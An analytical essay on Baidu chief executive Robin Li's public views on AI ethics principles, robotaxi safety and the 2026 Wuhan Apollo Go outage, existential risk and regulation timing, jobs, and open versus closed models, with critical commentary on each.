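# Robin Li's views on AI risk, AI ethics and open versus closed models

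## Robin Li and his four AI ethics principles of 2018

Robin Li (Li Yanhong in Chinese) is the co-founder, chairman and chief executive of Baidu, which runs China's most popular search engine. He has talked publicly about AI ethics since 2018, and has also discussed how dangerous advanced AI is, whether developers should publish their models, and how many companies should build them. Baidu was founded in 2000 and adopted AI in 2010, according to *Baidu* (2025) by EOS at Federated Hermes, which presses companies on governance on behalf of large investors. A newspaper interviewer introduced Baidu as one of the first Chinese internet companies to work on AI, in an interview China Media Project published in English as *Robin Li on AI and the Private Sector* (2018).

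Li speaks as an AI developer. His company, Baidu, makes the ERNIE family of foundation models, which are large, costly AI models trained on broad data that developers can use to build many different products. On 31 August 2023 Baidu opened ERNIE Bot, a chatbot built on ERNIE and an early Chinese rival to ChatGPT, to the public. It released an updated ERNIE 5.0 in January 2026 (Baidu, 2026). Li also has some standing with the government. Time magazine's 2023 profile called him a trusted voice on regulation and noted that Baidu had just become a leader of the national standards group's task force on large language models. He has sat on the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), an advisory body, where he called for government-led research into AI ethics, as Xinhua reported in *Baidu CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened* (2019).

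### The speech in Guiyang

Li set out his principles in late May 2018 at a big data expo in Guiyang, in south-western China. China Electronics News (中国电子报), in *2018中国国际大数据产业博览会* (2018), printed an edited digest of the speech on 29 May. AI, Li said, called for new rules, new values and a new ethics, and every new AI product should follow ideas that everyone shares. He named four:

- The highest principle of AI is that it should be safe and controllable. His example was a driverless car.
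- All companies and all people should be able to obtain AI technology on equal terms. It should not become the preserve of a few large companies.
- Personalised recommendation should teach people things of value and make them better. It should not seize users' time.
- The ultimate ideal of AI is to bring people more freedom and possibility. People now work five days and rest two; in future, he said, they might work two and rest five.

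He ended on AI's mission, which was to be loyal to people and serve them, and not to replace them.

Two months earlier Li had drawn criticism in China for a remark about privacy. At the China Development Forum in Beijing on 26 March, he said that Chinese consumers are often willing to let companies use certain personal data in exchange for convenience. The fuller text in Pandaily's *Baidu CEO* (2018) is milder than the line that drew the criticism. Li made the trade conditional on privacy protection, called the security of user data the lifeline of every internet company, and said that data use had to respect users' rights and interests. Still, he was describing what users would tolerate, which a company can easily mistake for consent. None of the four Guiyang principles deals with privacy, which is surprising so soon after the criticism.

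### What the principles ask for

Calling safety the "highest" principle ought to mean that a company puts it ahead of speed, cost and convenience whenever they conflict. Li did not say who has to be safe. The Chinese word, *anquan*, covers both safety from accidents and security against threats, and DigiChina's *Translation* of a Chinese expert group's 2019 governance principles renders it as "safe/secure" for that reason. A driverless car could be safe for its passenger and dangerous to a cyclist, or safe for both and still a problem for the police. "Controllable" is also ambiguous. The person in control might be the passenger, the operator's remote staff, the manufacturer or the state, and they will sometimes want different things from the car.

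Li had already shown how he would measure safety from accidents. At the forum in March, about a week after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, he complained that 500 people die every day in car accidents without anyone seeming to care, while one Uber crash had alarmed the whole world. Caixin Global's *Driverless Cars to Operate on Public Roads In Next Few Years* (2018) reports that he also predicted driverless cars would be on public roads within five years and that people would find them safer than cars with human drivers. His timing held up, as Baidu had 200 driverless taxis in Wuhan alone by 2023, according to Time. So for Li a safe car is one that does better than human drivers on average. By that test, a crash rate above the human one would be a breach, but he offered no test for control.

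The equal-access principle is the most concrete of the four as he gave it in Guiyang. A market in which only a handful of large companies could use advanced AI would clearly violate it. He didn't mention price or say whether renting a model from its owner counts as equal access, a question that bears on his later defence of closed models. His wording soon became weaker. In his 17 September speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, reproduced in Fujian University of Technology's *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*, he spoke of a vision to "promote" *more* equal access to technological ability and no longer mentioned the few large companies. He told the same audience that only a minority of firms could do AI research or run AI platforms, and that the rest should build on open-source code and other people's platforms instead of reinventing the wheel. That is a sensible business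 strategy, but it reduces equal access to everyone being allowed to become a customer.

The principle about recommendation changed more. In Guiyang it was a rule about a product that Baidu itself made, and it named a specific vice. An engineer could check for a breach by asking whether the company tunes its feed to keep people scrolling. Four months later, in Shanghai, Li's version was that AI exists to teach people and help them grow, and not to replace or surpass them. Recommendation had gone, and so had users' time. The official English in a press release from Baidu (2023) follows the Shanghai version: AI should "empower mankind to learn and grow instead of surpassing and replacing mankind." The part about replacement was not new, since Li had used it in Guiyang as his closing thought about AI's mission. It seems to have moved up into the principle and pushed out the rule about attention.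 (The Guiyang text is a digest, so he may have said more on the day.)

The new wording is grander and harder to apply. Taken literally, it rules out driverless cars, which replace taxi drivers and which Li praises because they drive better. He must mean something looser. In Shanghai he said he was not very worried about mass unemployment, because every technological revolution has replaced a great deal of labour while creating new work. Read that way, the principle lets machines replace people in any number of jobs as long as they do not replace people as such. I doubt any product now on sale could fail this test.

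Li presented "more freedom and possibility" as an ideal, so it is perhaps unfair to ask what would breach it. He thought AI might well turn labour from a way of earning a living into something people do because they feel a need to. Chinese listeners would have recognised the idea from Marx's *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, in which labour becomes life's prime want under communism. Marx had a view about who would own the machines, but Li does not say in the printed text who would pay people for the five days off.

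### From a speech to company policy

In October 2018 Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, a body set up to work out good practice across companies and civil society groups. In its announcement, the Partnership used Li's vocabulary of safety and controllability, and cited as evidence a safety report that Baidu had published that July on Apollo, its driverless-car programme. Joining brought Baidu's staff into working groups, including one on safety-critical AI, but did not bind the company to anything specific about its own products.

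Much of what is public about the following years comes from EOS. Its representatives raised the ethics of autonomous driving while attending a trial at Baidu's headquarters in 2019, and asked the company to publish principles on how it develops and uses AI. In 2020 they wrote to Li himself. Baidu replied in detail about blocking harmful content, training customers and reducing algorithmic bias. Its 2020 environmental, social and governance (ESG) report then included Li's four principles, which EOS summarises as safety, equality, empowerment and freedom. EOS was evidently not satisfied, because it kept asking for governance principles in 2022 and 2023.

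Baidu then set up a technology ethics committee. EOS dates it to November 2023, but according to SCMP's *Baidu names JD.com CEO as independent director and sets up ethics committee*, Baidu set it up in October and announced it with its results the following month. The committee's stated job was to "guide the practices of technology professionals" at the firm. Nothing in the announcement suggests that it could stop a launch.

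In August 2024 Baidu published its AI Ethics Measures, five years after EOS first asked. According to EOS, they build on the four principles and add oversight by the committee, continuing staff training, work on industry standards and engagement with outside parties. EOS was pleased and said the document covered many of the things it would expect to see, though this account comes from a case study of its own successful lobbying, which is unlikely to be harshly critical. When the two sides finally met in Beijing that year, EOS also asked Baidu to describe "no-go" areas, meaning uses of AI whose risk Baidu would consider unacceptable.

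I think it was right to ask Baidu for a list of forbidden uses. Nearly all the difficulties with the four principles arise because no act would clearly break them, and a list would identify some that did. It would also mean giving up possible sales, because customers might want to buy what was on it. Training and standards work cost much less, and Baidu has done plenty of both; by 2023 it said it had contributed to almost 100 standards on AI safety and ethics. EOS's January 2025 case study does not record Baidu agreeing to name any forbidden uses.

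### Ten times safer than a human driver

Li chose the driverless car as his example of safety and control, and Baidu now runs one of the world's largest robotaxi services, Apollo Go. By the end of October 2026 it had reached 30 cities and more than 390 million kilometres of autonomous driving. On 17 November, at the APEC CEO Summit in Shenzhen, Li said that driverless taxis in service have a safety record about ten times as good as human drivers'. The headline of Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record* (2026) attributes the figure to Apollo Go, but the article's text and the Chinese report from ifeng (凤凰网), *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026), both report him as speaking about robotaxis in general.

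The claim is reasonable for robotaxis in general, mostly because of data from an American competitor. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, compared more than 220 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas over the same period, counting crashes regardless of fault. Its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off. The first figure is roughly a seventeenfold improvement and the second is between fivefold and sixfold, so "about ten" is fair for a speech. These are the company's own numbers, but Waymo also publishes confidence intervals and results for individual cities.

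The evidence for Apollo Go is much thinner. The same "10X" appears in Helen Pan's *Reimagining Mobility*, an undated set of slides by the general manager of Baidu's American self-driving business. Pan adds that insurance claims run at one fourteenth of a human benchmark and that there had been no major accidents in 170 million kilometres. She does not say where the benchmark comes from or what makes an accident major. It is also unclear how one fourteenth of the claims becomes ten times the safety, so the "10X" presumably rests on another comparison. Apollo Go's own pages don't answer these questions either. *People want safer, accident-free urban mobility* gives 300 million kilometres of "safe" driving but no crash rate, and the Apollo Go home page gives 330 million "without a single major accident".

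*Baidu and the Global Competition for Robotaxis*, from the newsletter itcanthink, reports one actual rate from Baidu, an airbag deployment every 10.1 million kilometres. That is about 0.16 per million miles, against 0.35 for Waymo, though bigger cars and higher speeds in America could explain the gap, according to the newsletter. If that rate held over Pan's 170 million kilometres, there were about seventeen airbag deployments, none in a crash that counted as major. Nobody seems to have published the rate for human drivers on the same Chinese streets, so the claim that Apollo Go is ten times better has no baseline.

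The distance driven is not enough on its own to show that the fleet's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. If a fleet drives *N* kilometres without killing anyone, the standard 95% upper bound on its death rate is about 3/*N*. To show that this is at most a tenth of the human rate *r*, the fleet needs 3/*N* ≤ *r*/10, or *N* ≥ 30/*r*, which is the distance over which human drivers would kill thirty people on average. Even on the generous assumption that all 390 million kilometres were free of deaths, that distance would be enough only if human drivers on those roads killed nearly eight people per 100 million kilometres. The American average is below one. Some of the distance was also not fully driverless. Of the 350 million kilometres Baidu had reported by the middle of 2026, some 240 million were, according to FintecDaily (金融科技日报), *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The rest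 presumably had a safety operator on board. Injuries and insurance claims are common enough to settle the question sooner, so Pan's figure of one fourteenth would be useful if it came with a method.

I think Apollo Go is probably safer than the average human driver, but Baidu has not yet shown publicly that it is ten times safer. Tony Han, who runs the rival Chinese robotaxi company WeRide, has forecast the same figure for the coming decade, as Gioino reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026).

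### The night the cars stopped in Wuhan

Crash rates measure safety but not controllability, and "safe and controllable" requires both. On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars stopped across Wuhan, the service's largest fully driverless zone in China. Police began getting calls about cars blocking the road at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. Many had stopped on ring roads and flyovers, and some passengers sat there for close to two hours.

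One passenger told a reporter that after waiting ten minutes he pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds, opened the door and walked away. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), written a hundred days after the outage, describes others stuck on an elevated road who got no useful help from the SOS button or the rear-seat phone until traffic police got them out. Police reported no injuries, but there were rear-end collisions, and Wang (2026) mentions videos of them in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*.

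Police attributed the halt to a suspected system failure. ifeng reported that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" routine that made each of them stop where it was. An industry source quoted in the Chinese press said the safety system had worked as intended, and pointed out that Waymo's cars had also stopped in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out the traffic lights. That defence has some merit, since a single car that can't interpret its situation is usually safer stopping than carrying on. But a crash rate per kilometre barely reflects the danger of a hundred cars stopping together on fast roads. Unlike human drivers, who mostly fail one at a time, cars that depend on a shared connection can all fail at once, and Wang suggests that such failures may be harder on operators than isolated accidents.

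So the events in Wuhan do little to weaken Li's ten-times figure, but they pose a considerable problem for his principle that AI should be controllable. The passengers could not direct the cars, and Baidu evidently could not move them remotely either, which any meaningful standard of "controllable" should rule out.

The Chinese government responded a few weeks later by suspending new autonomous-driving permits nationwide, and it began granting them again in July, as San Vicente reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). Meanwhile, officials finished drafting a compulsory national standard. It requires a self-driving system that loses its connection or its remote help to work out a reasonable response using its onboard systems, rather than leave the problem to remote staff. This requirement is narrower than Li's principle and much more useful, because a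 car can be tested against it.

Apollo Go began taking passengers again in Wuhan's outer districts in August. Wuhan's transport bureau had promised in April to make the findings of its investigation public. As of early September, Apollo Go had still not disclosed what caused the failure or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily.

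## Whether advanced AI is dangerous, and what governments should do

The robotaxi failure in Wuhan was a small loss of control. Some researchers worry about existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Li has mostly mentioned the subject in passing. In 2019 he said AI would never dominate people, in 2023 he called stagnation a greater danger than innovation, and in 2025 he doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was real. Any of these claims could be true even if the others were false, so each needs to be assessed separately.

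### Whether AI could dominate people

In March 2019, Li said people need not worry about AI surpassing and dominating humans, because the technology had not reached that step and never would (Zhang, 2019, *Tech suggestions and proposals from the 2019 two sessions*). He was then a member of the CPPCC, which advises the government. The wording is a reporter's paraphrase and includes no argument for why AI would never reach that step.

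A machine can surpass people at one task, as a calculator does, or at most tasks, without dominating them. Dominating people means acting against their wishes when they can't stop it. Li plainly did not mean to rule out machines surpassing people at single tasks. According to China Daily's *AI ethics to come into focus as technology develops* (2019), three days after Zhang's report Li told a full meeting of the CPPCC that machines already exceeded human ability in certain respects and might partly replace people in making decisions.

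By 2025 Li expected AI to outperform people much more widely. In an article for People's Daily Online that March, reprinted by ijiwei, he wrote that we will have AI with superhuman intelligence and that each of us may have a brilliant AI lawyer, doctor and teacher. The same article repeats his principle that AI exists to help people grow and not to surpass them, which is consistent with his prediction of superhuman AI only if "surpass" is read very loosely.

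Results in mathematics have since lent him some support on superhuman intelligence. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, and in 2026 AI solved research problems that had been open for decades. These results weaken the easiest argument for Li's "never", which is that machines will not become clever enough, but they do not refute it, because a model that proves theorems has not taken control of anything. Without that argument, Li would have to argue that people will always stay in charge of machines cleverer than themselves. That may turn out to be true, but demanding that developers make AI "safe and controllable" is not evidence that they will.

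Li's own experience is also a reason for caution about "never". In November 2025 he told Time that a year earlier he could not have imagined AI looking so powerful (Campbell, 2026, *Baidu’s Robin Li on China’s Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*).

Li could have defended a weaker claim, such as the position of one major Chinese state-affiliated think tank. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the think tank accepts that people could lose control of AGI but ranks the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it thinks this is unlikely in the near term. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that some of China's leading computer scientists had begun to discuss such risks in public by about 2020. One of them, Wen Gao, co-wrote a 2021 paper on the dangers of AGI and technical ways to control it.

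In July 2026, Xi Jinping spoke of the risk of "loss of control" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Rebecca Arcesati, a China analyst writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls this his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI, though she doubts that he meant alignment as the international safety community understands it. Chinese regulators still focus on information security and politically sensitive content, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Even so, Li's "never" is now a stronger claim than the official position.

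### Stagnation as the greater danger

At the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin on 18 May 2023, Li said the greatest danger to humanity was the unpredictable risk of carrying on by inertia "without inventing, creating or progressing", rather than the uncertainty that innovation brings (translation from Pandaily's *Baidu's Robin Li Says AI Cannot Replace Humans*). He was answering fears about jobs, so it may be unfair to treat the line as a considered view on extinction. But he spoke of danger to "humanity", and a year later in Paris he said he feared that AI was not improving fast enough, Yicai Global reported.

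Stagnation does cause harm, as Li's favourite example shows. If 500 people die on the roads every day and driverless cars would prevent nine in ten of those deaths, each month of delay in replacing human drivers means about 13,500 avoidable deaths. That is a strong reason to hurry driverless cars, but a much weaker reason to hurry a general-purpose model whose benefits are less certain and whose dangers are different.

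In Tianjin, Li said which of the two dangers was greater, but he didn't compare how likely each one is or how much it would destroy, which he would need to do to support the claim. He also compared innovation with no innovation at all, which hardly anyone proposes, while the choice governments and companies make is whether to go faster or slower.

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends heavily on numbers Li left out, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that a six-month pause would delay progress by half a year and that a catastrophe would set it back by a century. The pause is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.5/100, or half a percentage point. Anyone who thinks the danger is practically zero, or that pausing would not reduce it, will reject the pause. But extinction would be permanent, whereas a country that stagnates for twenty years can usually start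 growing again. Because extinction would destroy far more than a century of progress, an even smaller reduction in its probability would justify the pause.

### Doubts about AGI

Li expresses his scepticism about AGI more carefully. He told Campbell that he was "not even convinced" there was such a thing as one model that fits every purpose and is better than anyone at everything. He said he did not think about AGI a lot because Baidu trains its models to solve problems in its own applications, and that even someone as clever as Einstein would struggle to solve a problem he didn't know existed.

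The Einstein point is a good one about business. A model in California may have no information about what slows down a particular factory in Guangdong, and a company that has that information can build something useful with a weaker model. Li has kept to this view. At the APEC CEO Summit in November 2026, he said the most urgent task was to find uses of AI that raise companies' revenue and profits, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks* (2026).

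But his definition of AGI has become more demanding. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in May 2024, he said that AGI meant AI as smart as a human, that it was more than ten years away and that nobody knew how to get there, NBC Bay Area reported. In his March 2025 article, he called models trained on text, images, sound and video together an important step towards AGI. Eight months later he described AGI as AI that beats everyone at everything, and doubted that it made sense. This stronger version is much easier to doubt, and doubting it gives little reason to doubt the version he described in Paris.

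The worry about losing control of AI also doesn't depend on a system being good at everything. The system would only have to be very good at the things that give it power, such as breaking into computers, persuading people and copying itself. It could be bad at other tasks, such as selling pomelos on a livestream, a use of AI that Li recommended in 2025. Several specialised systems working together might pose the same risk as one.

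In May 2026, at a Baidu conference about deploying AI agents at scale, Li gave a keynote on "self-evolution", which he described as a defining theme of the AI era (TechNode, 2026). If the term includes agents that improve themselves, it covers one of the developments that safety researchers watch most closely, whether or not anyone calls the result AGI.

### Two former Baidu executives

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* is the best short statement of the opposing view. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories can agree with this without thinking extinction is likely, as long as they think the chance is large enough, and the loss final enough, to justify serious work now.

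Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who is now a dean at Tsinghua University, signed it. He has also signed three statements from the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. He helped convene the meeting near Oxford, where participants warned that uncontrolled development of frontier AI could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Zhang has worked inside the Chinese industry, so Li could hardly dismiss the worry as an American one.

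Andrew Ng took the other side in 2015, when he was Baidu's chief scientist. He told Harris (2015), in *Baidu’s chief scientist explains why computers won’t take over the world*, that talk of killer robots and superintelligence was overblown. He said almost all the value in AI came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples to match an input to an output, such as a picture to the word "person". People also learn in many other ways, he said, and researchers had not yet found the right ideas for those.

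That argument was a fair description of AI in 2015, but it is now out of date. Developers now train large models first on huge amounts of unlabelled text, from which the models learn a wide range of skills. Ng's version was better than Li's in one respect, because he said what the technology lacked, so readers could later check whether it still lacked it. He also admitted that he might be wrong about whether the hype had peaked.

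### What Li asked the government to do

Li made his most detailed public request to the government at the 2019 CPPCC session, where he also dismissed the idea that AI would dominate humans. He submitted three proposals, on AI ethics, intelligent transport and electronic medical records, and on 10 March he presented the case for AI ethics to the full meeting in the Great Hall of the People. Pony Ma, the head of Tencent, separately proposed ethical rules for AI, big data and gene editing, as Meng (2019) reports in *China’s tech billionaires back ethical rules to guide development of AI*.

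According to China Daily, Li argued that machines would soon be more than tools. They would drive, diagnose illness and teach, and society would have to decide who was responsible for what. Companies might combine personal and behavioural data to serve people better, but misuse would threaten privacy. He said China led the world in AI research and use but had only just begun to discuss AI ethics. He mentioned principles that "some domestic enterprises" had put forward and listed his own four without naming Baidu.

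He then asked for several things:

- Government departments should bring together experts, AI companies, industrial users and the public for research and "top-level design", a Chinese political term for planning a whole system from the centre.
- Researchers should clarify principles on security, privacy and fairness. Guidelines and evaluations should follow.
- Leading companies should set an example in recommendation, driverless cars and virtual reality, and build the principles into their products.
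- China should help write global AI principles, identify restricted areas and contribute ideas from its own traditions.

Li's proposal was more practical than his four principles. He brought back recommendation, which had dropped out of the principles the previous autumn, as a field in which companies should act. His mention of restricted areas is also notable because EOS later asked Baidu itself for a list of unacceptable uses. But Li asked for research, guidelines and good examples, with companies like Baidu helping to write the guidelines and showing others how to follow them. China Daily's account mentions no penalties and no regulator with the power to stop a product.

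In June 2019 a national expert committee published eight AI governance principles. In DigiChina's translation, they cover security, privacy and fairness, and call for continued research into future risks from increasingly advanced AI. There is no good reason to credit Li with the principles. The State Council's 2017 AI plan had already set 2020 as the date for ethical standards in some fields, as Li pointed out in his speech.

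Li's other known CPPCC proposals on AI were mostly about building and using it:

- In 2015 he proposed a "China Brain" plan, under which the state would build the world's largest AI platform and open it to government bodies, companies and research institutes, as he recalled in an internal speech at Baidu in May 2023.
- In 2021 he proposed faster commercialisation of self-driving vehicles, smart devices for elderly care, freer sharing of information with stronger supervision of data security, and more AI training, according to Zhao (2021), in *Baidu CEO on how technology is changing the world*.

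Li's membership of the advisory body lasted ten years. The Taipei Times (2013) reported his appointment in February 2013, for a term that usually runs five years. The China Project's *Beijing reshuffles advisory body ahead of Two Sessions conclave in March* (2023) noted that he was not on the January 2023 list for the new committee, so his membership ended when that committee took over in March. Bloomberg expected his influence to shrink as chip researchers and engineers replaced internet tycoons. That July, Baidu became head of the task force on language-model standards, which gave him another way to make his views heard.

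### Half a step behind the technology

Li's advice on when to act has moved towards waiting. In 2019 he wanted people to think early about ethical problems such as privacy. On 26 June 2023, at a World Internet Conference event in Shandong, he gave priority to preventing risk but wanted room for experiment and correction, as Ma (2023) reports in *Building secure, trusted AI*. He also called for comprehensive laws and ethical standards. Lv and Liu (2023), in *AliCloud, Baidu, and 360 Bosses ‘See Eye to Eye’*, describe him as asking for a mechanism to tolerate flaws and correct errors. Baidu was then about to open ERNIE Bot to the public, so it had an obvious interest in tolerance for a chatbot's mistakes.

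That September he told Time that the standards task force had shifted to "a more build-than-regulate mindset", and that he hoped to offer more public services soon. In November 2025 he told Campbell that there should be guardrails, but that regulators should stay half a step back, watch how the technology evolves and then put in the right rules. He said rules that come ahead of the technology would be a "speed bump for innovation".

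His reason is that regulators can hardly be expected to understand foundation models better than the people who build them. This is true, and regulators who act early can easily target the wrong thing. But waiting does not obviously help, because if the technology keeps changing quickly, regulators who wait will learn only about older models. They could instead narrow the gap directly by hiring specialists or requiring developers to disclose test results. Developers also have a commercial interest in the rules, so their greater knowledge can't by itself settle whether regulators should wait.

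Regulating "half a step behind" also has different effects in different countries. Li explained that in some American states a company may run driverless cars if no rule forbids it, while in China it may not until a rule allows it. Late regulation therefore leaves the cars on the road in Texas but keeps them off it in China. Li wants the state to act early when he needs its permission. In 2021 he said it was about time for the authorities to begin large-scale commercialisation, and in his 2025 article he complained about strict limits on fleet size.

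Li bases his view of innovation in general on trial and correction. In a speech translated in Lancaster University's *Baidu's Robin Li on Artificial Intelligence*, he described a blind person solving a Rubik's cube at one turn a second. He said it would take 137 billion years without feedback, but two and a half minutes if someone said after each turn whether it had helped. The example works because every turn of a cube can be reversed, whereas feedback on a mistake that can't be undone comes too late to help.

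Li's approach is reasonable for many products. The draft standard that followed the Wuhan outage dealt with the actual fault, which officials might not have foreseen. But if an AI system escaped human control, nobody might be able to write the next rule. Li's view of timing therefore depends heavily on his claim that AI will "never" dominate people. If he is right, regulators can learn from AI's failures, but if he might be wrong, they need some rules in place beforehand. They could write these without predicting the technology in detail, by requiring tests before release and specifying in advance which results would block it. Kendra Schaefer, a technology policy analyst writing in DigiChina's forum, expects China to tighten pre-release testing after Xi's speech.

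Li also recalled the American call in early 2023 for a six-month pause in developing foundation models to make sure they were safe. "Nothing really happened in China," he told Campbell. He said people there talked less about regulation, but rules did guide development. He did not argue against the pause on its merits. It might have given Baidu time to catch up, since the open letter asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Li had said that spring that Baidu was about two months behind ChatGPT. An English-language news search found no remark by Li in 2026 on superintelligence or a slowdown.

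### Jobs

Li has become less optimistic about jobs. In Tianjin in 2023, he said he was not worried that large models would reduce job opportunities, citing the same historical reason as in Shanghai in 2018. In November 2025, he still expected more jobs in the long run, but acknowledged to Campbell that higher productivity would put "downward pressure" on employment in the near term and that "we need to find ways to handle this".

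The remedies he offers are small compared with the problem. He said Americans talk about a universal basic income, while the Chinese talk about new work such as labelling data, and Baidu has helped many cities set up labelling centres that employ thousands of people. In his 2025 article, he adds that advertised jobs for intelligent-driving engineers had grown by 49% in a year, citing a Peking University report. Without the starting number of jobs, we can't tell how many displaced workers the new posts could absorb. Many of those workers would be taxi drivers, who would need a lot of retraining to become engineers.

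## Open versus closed models

In 2024 Li argued repeatedly that the best AI models should stay closed, and Baidu kept ERNIE closed. Since June 2025 Baidu has published several ERNIE models for anyone to download. His reasons before and after that change were almost entirely commercial.

### What "open" means

A trained language model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus a much smaller program that runs them. The developer of a closed model keeps the file private, and customers send requests to the developer's servers, usually through an API (an interface that lets one program call another). Anyone can download the file of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and train it further. Open source in the strict sense also requires publishing everything else a person would need to study, change and rebuild the model, including the training data.

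Most "open source" models are only open-weight, as Li pointed out to Campbell in November 2025. He said people can see the weights but not the data behind them, so they "cannot really replicate" the developer's work. A Chinese journal article, *人工智能时代的开源与闭源技术模式探讨*, likewise lists Meta's Llama 2 and 3 and the French model Mistral 7B as having closed data.

Li and most reporters call all of these models "open source", but their licences differ. Meta releases Llama under its own terms, while Mistral 7B has the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model.

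### Li's case for closed models

Li made his case in an internal speech on 11 April 2024, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 4 July, and in a staff session that leaked on 11 September.

In April, Li said that open models had very little significance (Liu 2024, *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu’s Li Says*). He said that those on the market were often small and unproven at scale, and that the best models in both China and America were closed. He also expected closed models to stay ahead permanently, according to Sina Technology's *Li Yanhong's internal speech revealed*.

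He also rejected the comparison with Linux, the free operating system that thousands of programmers have improved. A programmer who finds a fault can read the code, fix it and send the fix back. Li argued that nobody can do that with a file of weights, because outsiders can't tell "why the parameters are the way they are" (TechNode's translation). Meta invites people to contribute to Llama, he said, but Meta still develops it.

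This is a good argument about what a developer gains by publishing a model, but it applies much less to what users gain. A hospital can train an open model further on its own examples without knowing why any parameter has its value, and Baidu's engineers can't read ERNIE's parameters like code either. The hospital benefits even if Meta never sees the result.

Li's third reason was that closed models have a real business model, and that only a company that makes money can gather computing power and talent. His fourth was that a closed model is cheaper and faster to run than an open one of equal ability. In Shanghai, he said that an open model needs more parameters to match a closed one, which raises its inference cost (Liu, 2024, *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*). He acknowledged that open models were useful for teaching and academic research.

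(Li is often quoted as having called open models an "intellectual tax" in Shanghai, after a Chinese slang term for money people waste by not thinking. Liu's report of the talk does not include the phrase. At the same conference Fu Sheng, the head of the app company Cheetah Mobile, aimed the insult the other way and called paid closed models a sort of "stupid tax", according to TMTPost.)

### The cost argument in numbers

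Li made the cost argument most fully in a September speech, translated in Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024). He said that customers of a commercial model share the research costs and the GPUs, the chips that do the computing, and that Baidu kept its own GPUs more than 90% busy. A company running an open model has to find its own GPUs, and he asked how busy those would be.

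Suppose, for example, that a server costs $20 an hour and can answer 10,000 requests an hour. If customers use 90% of its capacity, each request costs about $0.0022. If they use 20%, each request costs $0.01, about four and a half times as much.

A company serving only its own staff could easily end up near 20%, since few of them work at night. It can't always save money by using a small machine, either. Baidu's *ERNIE 4.5 VL 424B A47B Base PT*, the download page for one of its largest open models, gives a sample command that requires sixteen GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The company pays for all sixteen regardless of how many requests it sends.

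So Li is right about a customer who runs a model alone. But he was comparing that customer's open model with a closed model shared by many customers. The saving comes from sharing hardware, which doesn't require secret weights. A cloud company can download an open-weight model, serve it to thousands of customers, keep its servers 90% busy and reach the same $0.0022.

Research costs weaken Li's claim to his staff that closed models have the lowest cost. Someone who downloads Llama pays none of Meta's research bill. If research adds, say, $0.001 to each request, the closed developer must charge at least $0.0032 to cover its costs, while a cloud company hosting somebody else's weights can charge $0.0022. This gives a developer a strong reason not to publish its weights, but it means customers pay more for the closed model.

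Li's Shanghai argument about size could still hold. If an open model needs twice the computing power to give equally good answers, it will cost $0.0044 per request at 90% use, however many customers share the server. But publishing a model does not slow it down, so whether it needs twice as much depends on how well its developer designed and trained it. Baidu has since demonstrated this by selling a model as a service and publishing its weights a couple of weeks later.

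### The replies in China

Zhou Hongyi, chief executive of the Chinese security company 360, said at a Harvard forum in April 2024 that it was "nonsense" to call open models inferior. Many people took this as an answer to Li, according to Caixin's *China Debates Pros and Cons of Open-Source AI Models* (2024).

Caixin also describes users who had better arguments against Li's view than calling it "nonsense." Liu Ming, a designer in Zhejiang, found closed models too expensive and risky for his work. By the end of 2023 he was running one of Alibaba's open Qwen models, which he judged as accurate as the closed alternatives. Xue Dong, a professor in Shanghai, built a psychological-support chatbot on open models after weighing the price and privacy problems of closed ones. Li thought such choices made little commercial sense. Two cases don't settle which kind of model is cheaper on average, but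 they show that some customers care about more than inference costs.

Alibaba offered an answer to Li's argument about money by giving away many of its models and hoping to earn from the cloud services people would use to run them. That works for a company with a cloud business, which Baidu also has. Li's argument is stronger for start-ups that sell only their models. They would find it much harder to earn money this way, because any cloud company could host the published weights without having paid to train them.

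Even Fu thought closed models might be slightly better, given the money and people behind them. He wanted both kinds to develop.

### Did closed models pull further ahead?

Caixin reports that Li expected closed models to gain a growing advantage as the technology advanced. In September he predicted more broadly that the differences between models would widen.

In late 2026 the best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones. That lead could be valuable by Li's own standard, since he told staff that staying six months ahead of competitors might be worth 70% of a market. However, showing that the gap has grown would take comparable measurements from 2024 and 2026.

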